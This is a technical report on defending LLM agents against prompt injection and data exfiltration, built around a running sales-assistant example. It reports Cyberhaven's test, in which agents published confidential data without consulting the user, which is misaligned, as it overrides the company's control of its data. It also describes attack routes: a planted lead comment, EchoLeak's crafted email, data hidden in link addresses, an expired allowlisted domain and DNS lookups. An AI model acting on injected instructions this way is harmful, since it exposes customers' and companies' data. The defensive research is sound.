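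A defence can also achieve a low attack success rate by preventing the agent from acting at all, as *MetaPermit* (2026) notes. Two teams with rival systems reran Progent and found that it blocked more legitimate work than the original results suggest. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, used GPT-4o and all four parts of AgentDojo. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, used a small open-weight model, Gemma 4 26B, and only the banking tasks. The task completion figures in the first row come from an earlier version of the Progent paper, as quoted in *NOMOS*. For the reruns, the last column counts tasks run without an attack.

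| Test of Progent | Attack success, without and with Progent | Tasks completed, without and with Progent |
|---|---|---|
| Original, GPT-4o | 39.9%, 1.0% | 79.4%, 76.3% |
| Rerun, GPT-4o | 45.6%, about 5% | about 81%, 68.0% |
| Rerun, Gemma 4 26B, banking only | 46.5%, 5.6% | 79.2%, 62.5% |

Both teams had an interest in making Progent look worse, and their reruns used only its automatic policies. But the teams found similar losses with very different models, so a company should expect to lose more than three tasks in a hundred.

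Yu and colleagues traced most of the remaining attacks to requests such as "pay the bill, like last month". Such a request doesn't name an account, so a policy based on it can't restrict where the money goes. Their own system relies on a standing rule that the agent may pay only accounts the user has named or paid before. It blocked all of these attacks but refused a legitimate payment to an account that appeared only on the bill.

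Progent's paper gives no running times, but the rule check is probably fast, because comparable checks in AgentCap, the system by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, took less than 0.2 milliseconds. Progent also has to call a language model to write and update its policies, which will take much longer. When developers install Progent as a proxy in front of the tools, it can't check tools built into the agent.

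### Forbidden combinations

AgentCap can also forbid an agent from holding two permissions at once, such as reading sensitive data and communicating externally. In the sales example, the assistant could not send external email once it had permission to read deal sizes. That would stop the leak to the competitor without tracking where the text came from. It would also stop Dana from using the assistant to look up a customer's deal and email that customer about it.

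With GPT-5.4, AgentCap reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 33.2% to zero in 949 scenarios, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell by 7.2 percentage points. With GPT-4o, 5.1% of attacks still succeeded. Some of these only tried to influence the agent's written answer, and others used arguments that the policy didn't restrict. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao haven't yet tested attackers who adapt to the system.

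Access rules can conflict even in a small policy. In a customer-service policy with eight permissions, their policy checker found that no agent could ever delete a customer, because the conditions for getting that permission contradicted a ban on combining permissions. That mistake was harmless, but the checker also looks for dangerous combinations that the policy fails to ban.

### AgentGuard and AgentBound

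*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) follows the ABAC design closely. It places a small client between the agent and its tools, and adding this client takes about ten lines of code. The client enforces a central server's decisions. Rules can refer to the agent's identity, role and trust level, the tool and its arguments, the destination address, and the history of the session. The server can apply a fixed rule, ask a language model or ask a person, and administrators can set rules through a form instead of writing code.

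That would suit Dana's company, but Luo and colleagues report no experiments, so a buyer would have to measure attack success, completed tasks and delay.

AgentGuard and Progent both check what an agent asks a tool to do, while *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) restricts what the tool's own program can do on the computer where it runs. It gives each MCP server a manifest, similar to an Android app's list of permissions, that states which kinds of access the server needs, such as files or the network. The user then approves particular folders and web addresses, and the server runs in a container, a closed environment that offers only those resources. If someone at Dana's company installed a malicious calendar tool, the container could stop it from reading her other files or contacting the attacker's server.

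Someone has to write the manifests, and the researchers had language models draft them for 296 popular servers. They sent 96 drafts to the servers' developers, of whom 17 accepted and 4 rejected them. The reported accuracy of 80.9% is therefore based on 21 answers. Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers to check the drafts, and 96.4% of the individual entries matched.

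Bühler and colleagues then ran 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound contained nine, although for one of these it blocked only some of the attack routes. It didn't stop an SQL injection against a database the server was allowed to use. It also didn't stop a poisoned tool description from redirecting cryptocurrency transfers, because the agent made the transfers with another, permitted tool. The container added roughly 0.1 to 0.4 seconds to a server's startup and less than a millisecond to each operation. The researchers didn't measure how many tasks agents completed.

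AgentBound could limit `send_email` to the company's mail server, but an email to an attacker goes through that server too, so Dana's company would still need a rule about recipients.

### Least privilege depends on the plan

None of these systems settles how much access a task really requires, because that depends on the plan the agent picks. Zhou and Zhang put their advice, to look first for a plan within the existing permissions, into symbols. For a goal *g*, let *Π_q(g)* be the plans that achieve it with at least quality *q*. Let *A(π)* be the permissions that plan *π* needs, and *G* the permissions the agent currently has. The agent should look for a plan such that

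*π ∈ Π_q(g) and A(π) ⊆ G*

If several plans qualify, the agent should weigh how much data each one exposes, along with the cost and the effort for the user.

In one example, an agent could prepare a report from approved records on the company's own machines, or it could fetch a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. Granting the second plan only the permissions it needs would technically satisfy least privilege, but the company would disclose data unnecessarily. MiniScope, which keeps credentials away from agents, can't prevent this because it chooses permissions for a plan that already exists. A system called Prudentia gives the planning model the policies before it plans, so they can influence the plan.

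The same choice arises when Dana's assistant checks whether a lead is already a customer. It could search for one company by name or download every account in North. The ABAC policy allows both, but the download puts all of North's deal sizes in the same context as text from strangers. A limit on rows per query would push the assistant towards the search.

Plans aren't always easy to rank. One may read highly sensitive records locally while another sends less sensitive ones outside. Zhou and Zhang suggest presenting such options with their trade-offs. They argue from examples and did not test how well current models would compare the plans.

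### Policies lost in translation

A correct policy can also lose its restrictions when a system converts it into an access token. In Zhou and Zhang's example, the policy lets an agent send a particular summary to Alice, but the token carries only a general permission to send mail (`mail.send`).

They propose a condition that every implementation of a policy should meet:

*α(ℰ(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧*

*P* is the approved policy, and *M(P)* is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. *ℰ(M(P))* is the set of all effects those controls allow. The function *α* translates these effects into the policy's terms, for example from a request to the mail service into "send this summary to Bob". *⟦P⟧* is everything the policy permits. The condition requires the policy to permit everything the implementation lets the agent do. It fails here because the credential allows an email to Bob and the policy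 doesn't.

The condition guards against excess access but doesn't guarantee a useful agent. For example, an implementation that blocks all email meets the condition because it allows nothing outside the policy. Software can verify the condition only if the policy and the tool descriptions use a sufficiently restricted language, the translation never omits a possible effect, and the tools have no unmonitored ways to act.

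The company can check the recipient and text of Dana's email either in the mail service or just before the tool call reaches the service. Checking the tool call is often the only practical option, because the company doesn't control which rules its mail provider's permissions can express.

Restrictions can get lost even earlier, when someone turns a written policy into rules. In tests of NOMOS on simulated travel bookings, one attack changed a calendar because the software's rule was less strict than the policy sentence it was supposed to enforce.

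### Should a language model write the rules?

Models can write rules far faster than administrators, and the Progent results strongly support letting them. The model's initial policy for each user request, without later updates, reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5%. Rules that people write or review can do even better. Manual review of every policy reduced the rate on AgentDojo to zero, and hand-written rules did the same on ASB.

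NOMOS has a model translate a company's policy document into rules once, before any agent runs. Yu and colleagues found that 29 of the 79 rules drafted from an airline's policy, and 7 of the 53 drafted from a retailer's, had defects that would have stopped them from working properly. The retailer's policy required the agent to authenticate customers first, but the model drafted a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. This included the tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have got past the first step. A frontier model made some of the same kinds of mistakes.

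Ordinary software can find such defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools, but it can't check whether a workable rule correctly expresses the policy. One telecom policy required checking that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model produced a rule that instead forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. The researchers found the error by replaying old conversations, in which the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests.

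In simulated customer service, the checked rules cut the share of the agent's data-changing calls that broke policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. They did not perform significantly worse than a set of 16 rules written by a person. However, the model could choose only from a list of conditions that people had prepared. Rules can also be too strict. In simulated Slack tasks, a repair to one rule cut successful attacks from 15 of 105 to none, but it also cut the share of harmless tasks completed from 57.1% to 14.3%.

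Models have more trouble when they have to infer a policy from examples. More and Sural gave Gemini and ChatGPT tables of who could access what and asked for ABAC rules that would explain the pattern. The models did well with a few users and resources, but as the numbers grew, accuracy fell and the policies became longer than necessary. Inferring rules this way is therefore a poor method for a large company to replace its existing permissions.

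### Should it decide the requests?

A model could also judge each request itself instead of applying fixed rules. *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes this but does not test it. In the paper's example, a senior manager and a junior analyst both ask for a summary of a financial report. A fixed rule would either give the analyst the report or refuse, but a model could consider the context and give the analyst an overview without client names or sensitive figures. The paper proposes a separate component to make these judgements, so that an attack on the agent's main model doesn't automatically compromise its permissions.

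The best result for a model that makes access decisions comes from *LLMAC* (Zisad and Hasan, 2026), which trained Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, on synthetic requests to a homework system. The model decided 98.5% of requests correctly, compared with 58.5% for an ABAC system and 14.5% for RBAC. But fixed rules had generated the correct answers, so a program containing those rules would have scored 100%. The comparison shows that the simpler policies left out conditions such as who had already reviewed a piece of homework, not that a model decides better than a complete set of rules. If a company's agents made 10,000 requests a day, a model with 98.5% accuracy would decide 150 of them wrongly.

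Fixed rules are the better choice wherever the company can state what it wants, such as keeping Dana's assistant out of South. They produce the same decision every time, and an administrator can read them. A model can help draft the rules, provided that software checks the drafts, someone replays old sessions against them and a person approves the result.

A deciding model is most useful for requests that the rules allow but a sensible employee would question. For example, it might flag an email to one of Dana's customers that mentions a competitor's deal size. If the model can only refuse requests, an attacker who fools it gains nothing beyond what the rules already permit, though its mistakes will still block some legitimate work.

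## How can data be kept from leaving once the agent has read it?

Dana's assistant is allowed to read a competitor's deal size and to email her customers. Access control checks these permissions one at a time, so it can miss a leak that uses both. Zhou and Zhang point out that being allowed to read a document doesn't imply being allowed to send it to anyone. Information-flow control tries to prevent such leaks by tracking where each piece of data came from and restricting where the data, or anything derived from it, may go.

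Such a leak doesn't need an attacker. Cyberhaven, a data security company, had agents built on five models prepare and publish a report on six months of product performance. The agents could read internal documents, including board papers and customer data identified as confidential. According to Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026), confidential information became public in 87 of 100 runs. Three open-weight models leaked it in 57 of 60 runs, and the other two in 30 of 40. The agents often recognised that material was confidential and published it anyway. Some of the leaked facts were worked into new text, where a filter that looks for confidential files would miss them.

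The simulated user told any agent that asked for permission to use its own judgement. But in 69 of the 87 leaks, the agent never raised the material with the user, and in 54 it published before the user had replied. Cyberhaven sells software against such leaks and tested only one task in one imaginary company, so the 87% figure is weak evidence about other deployments. The leaks themselves are well established, since human reviewers checked 29 of the runs and found that every one had made confidential information public.

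### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control gives each piece of data two labels. A confidentiality label says who may read it, and an integrity label says whether it comes from a trusted source. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example in which Alex asks an agent to deal with his unanswered emails. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales. Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. A reply based on both emails may go only to people who could read both:

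*{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}*

Marco isn't in the result, so the software holds the reply back.

In general, if *z* derives from *x* and *y*, its label is the join of theirs, *ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)*. When labels are lists of permitted readers, the join is the intersection of the lists. For integrity labels, one untrusted source makes the result untrusted. Nobody can say exactly which parts of its context a model drew on, so by default its output gets the join of all the labels in the context.

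Before each tool call, software can apply two rules to these labels:

- **Trusted action:** the agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision.
- **Permitted flow:** the agent may send data only if all recipients are among its readers, *recipients ⊆ readers*.

The second rule blocks the leak that the attribute-based policy for Dana's assistant allowed. Only Dana's team and the competitor may read the competitor's deal size, so the assistant can't email it to another customer, even one with a genuine address in North.

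Rules that restrict data flow need exceptions for real work. Declassification releases restricted data, as when Dana decides to show a customer an internal price list. Endorsement treats low-integrity data as trusted, as when she reads a lead's comment and vouches for it. An attacker could try to trigger either exception, so many systems release restricted data only when no untrusted data influenced the decision to send it. A tool in such a system can send data if the recipient is already allowed to see it or if the decision meets that condition.

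That protects against prompt injection but not against the agent's own mistakes. If all the documents in Cyberhaven's experiment had counted as trusted, the trusted-action rule would have allowed publishing them. A company that also wants to guard against such mistakes has to apply the permitted-flow rule every time.

### CaMeL: plan first, read later

These rules would make an ordinary agent nearly useless, because its context becomes untrusted as soon as it reads a lead, and the trusted-action rule then blocks every consequential step. In 2023 Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern to get around this. One model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted content, which is handled by a second, quarantined model that has no tools.

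CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds labels to this pattern. Based on the description in *CaMeLoT* (2026), it would handle Dana's request for a summary of the week's leads, one of them hostile, as follows:

1. The planning model receives Dana's request but no leads. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch this week's leads in North, have the quarantined model summarise and rank them, and show Dana the result.
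2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It calls `query_records`, stores the twelve leads in a variable and tags them with their origin and permitted readers.
3. The interpreter passes the leads to the quarantined model, which reads the planted comment along with the rest. Suppose the comment fools this model completely, and it writes out a request for other customers' details. The request is only text in a variable, because the model has no tools and the planner never reads its answer.
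4. The interpreter stores the answer in a new variable, which inherits the tags of the leads.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs the company's policies, which are small Python functions, on the tagged values. This program contains no step that reads customer accounts or sends email, and the comment can't add one.

The attacker can still distort the summary, for example by getting their own lead ranked first. The quarantined model also received all twelve leads, so it could leak the other eleven people's details through an image in the chat window, as in SalesBleed. The company therefore also has to check what that window displays.

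The tags matter most when the planned steps are risky. Suppose Dana asks the assistant to send a customer's contract to the address in a lead. The program has to extract an address from untrusted text, and the planted comment can supply the attacker's address instead. Separating the two models doesn't help, because the assistant carries out the steps Dana wanted. CaMeL's interpreter can still stop the email, since the attacker isn't among the contract's permitted readers.

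### FIDES: let the planner see what is safe

CaMeL's planner writes a whole program before it sees any results. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that instead plans one step at a time. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the planner's current context, FIDES replaces that data with the name of a variable. Dana's planner might see the date and region of each lead, with a name like `#comment_3#` in place of the comment.

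The planner can pass this variable to a tool or have the quarantined model answer a question about it. It can also read the text in the variable, but this makes its context untrusted, and the rules then restrict everything it does afterwards.

Some tasks depend on the content of the text. If Dana asks the assistant to mark every lead that wants a demonstration, the planner has to identify those leads. FIDES can limit the quarantined model's answer to yes or no. An attacker can make the answer wrong but can't fit an instruction into a single bit. The label includes the type of answer, so a policy can accept a yes or no derived from untrusted text while rejecting free text.

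*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that FIDES deliberately relaxes its guarantee of confidentiality. FIDES stops the agent from copying a secret into a message, but an outsider can still infer the secret from the agent's behaviour. For example, if the assistant sent an offer only to customers with deals above a million, receiving the offer would reveal that the recipient's deal was above that amount. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing it would mean forbidding nearly all visible actions once the agent has read something confidential.

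### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, pairing each ordinary task with every attack in the same simulated workplace. The table gives the number of pairs in which the attack succeeded, excluding cases they thought the benchmark had scored wrongly. The other columns show the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
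|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Labels and checks, nothing hidden | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted text recovered much of the work that the checks alone would have blocked, except in the travel tasks, where many tools may run after the agent has read untrusted text. Hiding the text wasn't enough by itself. When the researchers switched the checks off, the planner opened poisoned variables and 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES. A better model also helped. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

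The zeros depend on correct labels, and the researchers marked as untrusted exactly those fields that AgentDojo's attacks use, which a real company wouldn't know in advance. They also excluded attacks that changed the agent's text but not its actions. They used a fixed attack, which would be a serious weakness in a test of a filter but matters less here because the checks don't depend on the attack's wording. An adaptive attacker would instead look for a missing label or an overly permissive policy.

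A more basic objection is that in some tasks outside text has to guide the agent's plan. The researchers put 5% of the workspace tasks and 44% of the banking tasks in this category, and many of the banking tasks consist of reading a file and following its instructions. FIDES blocks most tasks of this kind on purpose. Its defenders can fairly reply that attackers want an agent that follows any payment instruction in a document, but that doesn't help a company whose invoices arrive as documents.

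Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, answer that such tests undersell information-flow control. The tests compare a protected agent working entirely alone with an unprotected one that may do anything, whereas real agents normally stop to ask a person before consequential actions. They counted how often each design would have to ask. Their own system, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and gives the planner the policies in advance. These are the results with GPT-5 on AgentDojo's 97 tasks:

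| Agent | Completed without asking | Completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52 |
| Labels and checks, nothing hidden | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7 |

Much of Prudentia's advantage comes from what it asks the user to approve. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser, Prudentia blocked every attack without asking the user anything. The WASP tasks only involved posting a comment or upvoting a post, so the agent never needed to read what strangers had written.

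The extra planning and reading use a lot of tokens. With GPT-4o on the workspace tasks, the average input per task rose from about 4,300 tokens with labels and checks alone to 8,600 with FIDES and 22,400 with Prudentia. On the banking tasks, it rose from 1,000 to 7,700 and 22,600. The average cost per task rose from 0.4–1.1 cents to 1.5–3.3 cents with FIDES and 3.9–6.3 cents with Prudentia. Kolluri and colleagues hadn't tried to reduce these costs. A few cents is cheap for a task that saves Dana ten minutes, but it adds up for an agent that sorts 100,000 documents a day.

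Users may also approve every exception, in which case the labels would block nothing. In Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts, most testers accepted a dangerous command, which casts doubt on Kolluri and colleagues' assumption that a person would stop any action caused by an injection. Seven requests are much easier to take seriously than 52, and an attacker can't prevent a request from appearing, because the labels trigger it, not the model. But endorsement makes a wrong answer more dangerous, because if Dana vouches for the hostile lead, every instruction in it counts as trusted.

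### Labels in real products

Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, in May 2026. Developers label the data each tool returns and specify which tools cannot run after the agent has read untrusted or private data. According to Microsoft's documentation, the software can block a violation, ask a person about it, or only record it. A company adding labels to an existing agent should begin with recording, which shows how much ordinary work the rules would interrupt.

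GitHub's tool server can now attach labels as well. Suppose a stranger posts a public issue asking for information from a private code repository. Once an employee's agent has read both the issue and the private code, its context is both untrusted and private, and the policy stops it from posting anything in public. The policy does not interrupt an agent that works only on public code or only on private code.

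Someone has to set these labels, and they may get them wrong. GitHub's server marks everything in a private repository as trusted. If Dana's company did the same with its customer database, the comments from the web form would count as trusted because the database is private. The company therefore has to label the comment field separately from fields such as the account name.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) says the software treats an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. The documentation says the default is untrusted and public, which is safer, but a company should check which one its version uses. Under either default, if nobody labelled `query_records`, the checks would treat the customer accounts as public.

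The best reply to this objection is that people can find and correct a wrong label, but they can't tell from a model's weights which attack will work on it next. Costa and colleagues also suggest that a company could relabel an untrusted document as trusted once an injection classifier has cleared it. The company would then lose its guarantee, because any injection the classifier missed would be labelled as trusted.

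Several groups are extending these designs. CaMeL checks policies while a program runs, so it may detect a forbidden step only partway through. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal language for the order of events, so that software can verify a plan before it runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) covers agents that pass work to each other. One agent can pass an instruction planted in a database to an email agent, whose planner treats it as an ordinary request. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the dual-model design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. It replaces data policies with limits on how the planner can call the quarantined model, and adds redundancy within that model's part of the system.

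### Simpler designs that do less

A company can get some of this protection without tracking labels if it accepts a less flexible agent. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees with current language models, and propose six patterns for agents with narrower jobs. Two of these are the dual LLM pattern and its extension in CaMeL, where the model writes a program. The table applies the other four to Dana's assistant.

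| Pattern | How the assistant would work | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed menu, such as "open this week's leads", and never sees the results | It can't summarise anything |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any lead | It can't react to what it finds, and a comment can still change the text of a planned email |
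| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each lead and returns a score from 1 to 5, and ordinary code sorts the scores | Dana gets a ranking but no summary |
| Context minimisation | The software turns the user's message into a database query, then deletes the message before the model writes its reply | The reply can't take up details of how the user phrased the request |

Context minimisation protects against direct injection, such as a customer who tries to talk a sales chatbot into a discount. Map-reduce suits Dana's leads best. Each model receives only one lead, so a hostile comment can't reach the other eleven. At worst, it can raise its own lead's score, which its author could also have done by inventing an attractive enquiry. If Dana wants summaries as well, the company could show each one next to its lead as plain text, without links or images.

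### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's lethal trifecta into a rule for designers. Within one session, an agent working on its own should have at most two of these properties:

- [A] It processes untrusted inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change data or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three has to work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Unlike the trifecta, the rule also covers changes to data.

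Dana's assistant has all three properties, and the company could remove any one of them. It could let the assistant read only leads from verified customers, block its access to customer accounts, or require Dana's approval for emails and record changes. Meta also allows an agent to change which properties it has during a session. For example, it might browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before opening internal systems.

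The rule is easy to remember and needs no labels, and a company could apply it to a list of its agents in an afternoon. But it is coarse. Once the assistant has read a lead, it needs approval even to send a customer their own contract, which a system that labels each value separately could allow. Hostile content can also carry over between sessions. If the assistant saves a note based on a hostile comment, it may read that note in the next session as trusted company data. Meta warns that users may approve actions without checking them and that the rule doesn't replace least privilege.

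### Closing the exits

All of these designs need a complete list of the ways data can leave, and companies keep missing some. In 2025 Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, a flaw in its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. A single crafted email could make Copilot send internal data to an outsider without the recipient clicking anything. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how the attack got past several defences in turn, including Microsoft's injection classifier and its removal of links. *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, 2025) gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that criminals had used it. Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’* (2025) describes it as another case of the lethal trifecta, with the stolen data leaving inside the address of a link.

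The simplest remedy is for the chat window to load no outside images and to show links as plain text. If users need working links, the software can allow only addresses copied unchanged from a trusted source, such as the company's own website, and refuse any that the agent composed, as Meta recommends for web requests. This prevents an attacker from using the agent to hide data, such as a customer list, in an address.

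Allowlists, which name the permitted destinations and block all others, also need maintenance. In the 2025 ForcedLeak attack on Agentforce, the data went to a domain on Salesforce's list of trusted addresses. The domain had expired, and according to O'Reilly, the researchers registered it again for about five dollars. The data then passed every check as ordinary traffic to an approved site. Each entry should have an owner inside the company and a review date, and software should raise an alarm before a listed domain expires.

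An allowlist entry can be too broad even if the domain's owner is trustworthy. If the list includes a file-sharing service where anyone can open an account, it also includes the attacker's account. The company should approve only its own folder on that service, not the whole domain.

Data can leave through name lookups, which are easy to forget. Before a computer connects to a website, it requests the site's numerical address from a name server, and that request can reach a server run by the domain's owner. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore receive data placed in a made-up name under that domain, even if a firewall then blocks the connection. To prevent this, the agent's environment should send all traffic through a proxy that looks up only approved names.

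Email is harder, because Dana's assistant has to write to people outside the company. An allowlist of known contacts would still let through the email that reveals a competitor's deal size, so the company needs the permitted-flow rule for email too.

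## What must an audit log record, and what can it prove?

Suppose a customer complains to Dana's company that a competitor knows what she paid. To find out whether a control failed or the rules allowed the leak, the company needs an audit log, a protected record of who or what took each action, under what authority and with what result. A good log can show that the sales assistant sent the figure, when it did so and whose request it was handling, but not why the model sent it. The log proves little if the agent or an administrator could have edited it.

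### Seven questions after an incident

An ordinary application log might show that an account ran a query at 09:14. With an agent, an investigator needs more than that.

| Question | What the log should hold |
|---|---|
| Who asked? | The user and the original request |
| Which agent acted? | Its identity, and the versions of the model, system prompt and tool descriptions |
| What had it read? | The ID and origin of every record, email or web page in its context |
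| Which tool did it call? | The tool's name and all arguments |
| Which rule allowed or blocked the call? | The rule and its version |
| Who approved it? | The person, the time and a digest of what they approved |
| What changed? | The old and new values, or the ID of the message sent |

Recording what the agent had read matters most for prompt injection, because a comment in an otherwise unrelated sales lead may have caused a harmful email. Recording versions matters because, without them, nobody can reconstruct what the system prompt contained before an edit. Recording old values lets the company restore a customer's contact address after an attacker has got the assistant to change it.

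### One blocked email

Here is a full record for the sales assistant. Dana asked for her summary of this week's leads, and the model followed instructions in a comment planted in one of them.

```
record:         58213
time:           2026-12-03 09:14:22 UTC
trace:          7c1e90
step:           4
user:           dana
agent:          sales-assistant 3.2
model:          vendor's model name, build 2026-11
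system prompt:  version 14
request:        summarise this week's leads (full text: item 9920)
had read:       leads 8801-8812 (web form, untrusted)
                214 accounts in North (database, confidential)
tool:           send_email, description version 2
arguments:      to: stranger@mail.example
                subject: Account list
                body: 18 kB (full text: item 9924, digest 5e07)
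decision:       blocked
rule:           email-3, version 7: recipient must be a contact
                on an account in the user's region
approved by:    nobody; this rule allows no override
effect:         none; message not sent
```

The enforcement point, the software that stopped the call, writes this record. On its own, the record is reassuring because it shows that a rule stopped an attack. The trace number links it to records of what else happened during the same request. Real trace numbers are much longer. The software around the model creates the number when Dana's message arrives and attaches it to every tool call, for example as a comment on the database query. The database then copies it into its own log. The model must not choose the number, or a hijacked agent could log its actions under another user's request.

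A search for 7c1e90 in all the company's logs finds five entries:

| Time | Log | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Chat software | Dana asks for a summary |
| 09:14:05 | Database | Returns 12 leads |
| 09:14:13 | Database | Returns 214 accounts |
| 09:14:22 | Enforcement point | Blocks the email |
| 09:14:31 | Chat software | Displays the summary |

A summary of twelve leads doesn't require 214 accounts, so the model had probably started following the comment by 09:14:13. Those accounts were still in its context when the chat window displayed the reply, nine seconds after the block. Blocking the email therefore doesn't rule out a leak, and the investigator has to check whether the reply contained an image or a link, which is how the data left in SalesBleed.

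The database's log also provides a check on the assistant's log, because it records how many rows the database returned as well as what the assistant requested. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems for this reason. They also note that tools may act outside the part of the system that a company monitors.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions

Dana's company buys software from several vendors, so it can search for a trace only if all the vendors' software records it in compatible ways. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats for this. Its traces consist of spans, each of which records one step with a start time, an end time and named attributes. Its *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* covers events for a model's inputs and outputs, metrics, spans for model calls and spans for agents. Under its *Semantic conventions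 for generative client AI spans*, a model-call span's name should combine the operation with the model's name.

According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, version 1.39 introduced conventions for MCP, version 1.40 added a span for retrieving documents, and version 1.41 made the tool's name a required part of the span for a tool call. These additions cover most of the steps in Dana's request.

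The conventions are unfinished, though. In May 2026 they still had the status "Development", with no public date for a stable version. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June so that they could change at their own pace, and had made no official release from it by 21 August.

For a company, this mostly means that attribute names change. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so an alarm that searches for the old name stops going off after the update. Software that already used the conventions keeps the names from version 1.36 or earlier by default until someone switches it over, so two products in the same company may use different names for the same fact. The company should still adopt the conventions, but translate their attribute names into its own field names as records arrive and test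 its alarms after every update.

Engineers built tracing to find slow or broken steps, but an audit log has stricter requirements. Tracing systems often keep only a sample of requests to save money. If the company kept one trace in ten, it would have a 90% chance of losing the only trace of an attack. The company will probably also have to add its own attributes to record the policy rule and the approver.

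### Hash chains and why they need an anchor

An attacker who takes over an administrator's account may want to change the log afterwards, and so may the administrator. A hash chain makes such changes visible. It uses a hash function *H*, such as SHA-256, which turns any input into a short digest. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest. Each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

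*h_i = H(h_(i−1), record_i)*

The chain starts from a fixed value, *h_0*. With three records from Dana's trace and invented four-character hashes, it looks like this:

| *i* | Record | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Database returned 12 leads | *h_1 = H(h_0, record_1)* = 3a1f |
| 2 | Database returned 214 accounts | *h_2 = H(3a1f, record_2)* = c20b |
| 3 | Email blocked | *h_3 = H(c20b, record_3)* = f94d |

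Suppose Omar wants to hide how much the assistant read and changes "214" to "4" in the second record. Anyone who recomputes that record's hash now gets, say, 77e2, which doesn't match the stored c20b. If he also replaces c20b with 77e2, the third record fails the check, because *H(77e2, record_3)* isn't f94d.

But the formula is public, so if Omar can write to the whole file, he can also recompute the third hash and store the result, 08b6. Every check then passes. He could also delete the third record, since the first two form a valid chain without it. If one party can rewrite the whole chain, passing the checks proves only that the log is internally consistent.

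Anchoring fixes this. The logging software regularly sends the latest hash and the number of records to a place that Omar can't alter, such as an outside auditor, a timestamping service, or another department's storage where nobody can overwrite files. If the auditor received "3 records, f94d" at 09:15, Omar's version ending in 08b6 doesn't match, and neither does one with only two records. He can't construct a different history that ends in f94d. One short hash protects everything before it, so the software needs to send very little data, and the auditor learns nothing about customers.

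Omar can still rewrite whatever the software has recorded since the last anchor. If the software anchors once an hour, he can alter up to an hour of records, so a busy agent needs shorter intervals. A mismatch shows that someone changed the log, but the company needs a second copy to recover the original. If the software wrote a false record when an event happened, or wrote none, the chain preserves the false record or the gap.

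### The Copilot audit gap

Microsoft 365 Copilot had that last problem in 2025. When Copilot summarises a file for a user, the audit log should show that it opened the file. Zack Korman's blog post for the security training company Pistachio, *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, reports that he discovered on 4 July that this didn't always happen. He could cause the gap by asking Copilot to leave out the link to the file. Accounts differ slightly on what the log then contained. heise online's *AI assistant* describes an empty entry, while Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) says the audit event didn't capture the file's name.

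An employee about to join a competitor could therefore have gone through confidential files without leaving a record of which ones. The gap could also appear by chance, which is how Korman found it while testing a product that relied on the log. He later learned that Michael Bargury of Zenity, the company behind the SalesBleed research, had reported the same problem a year earlier.

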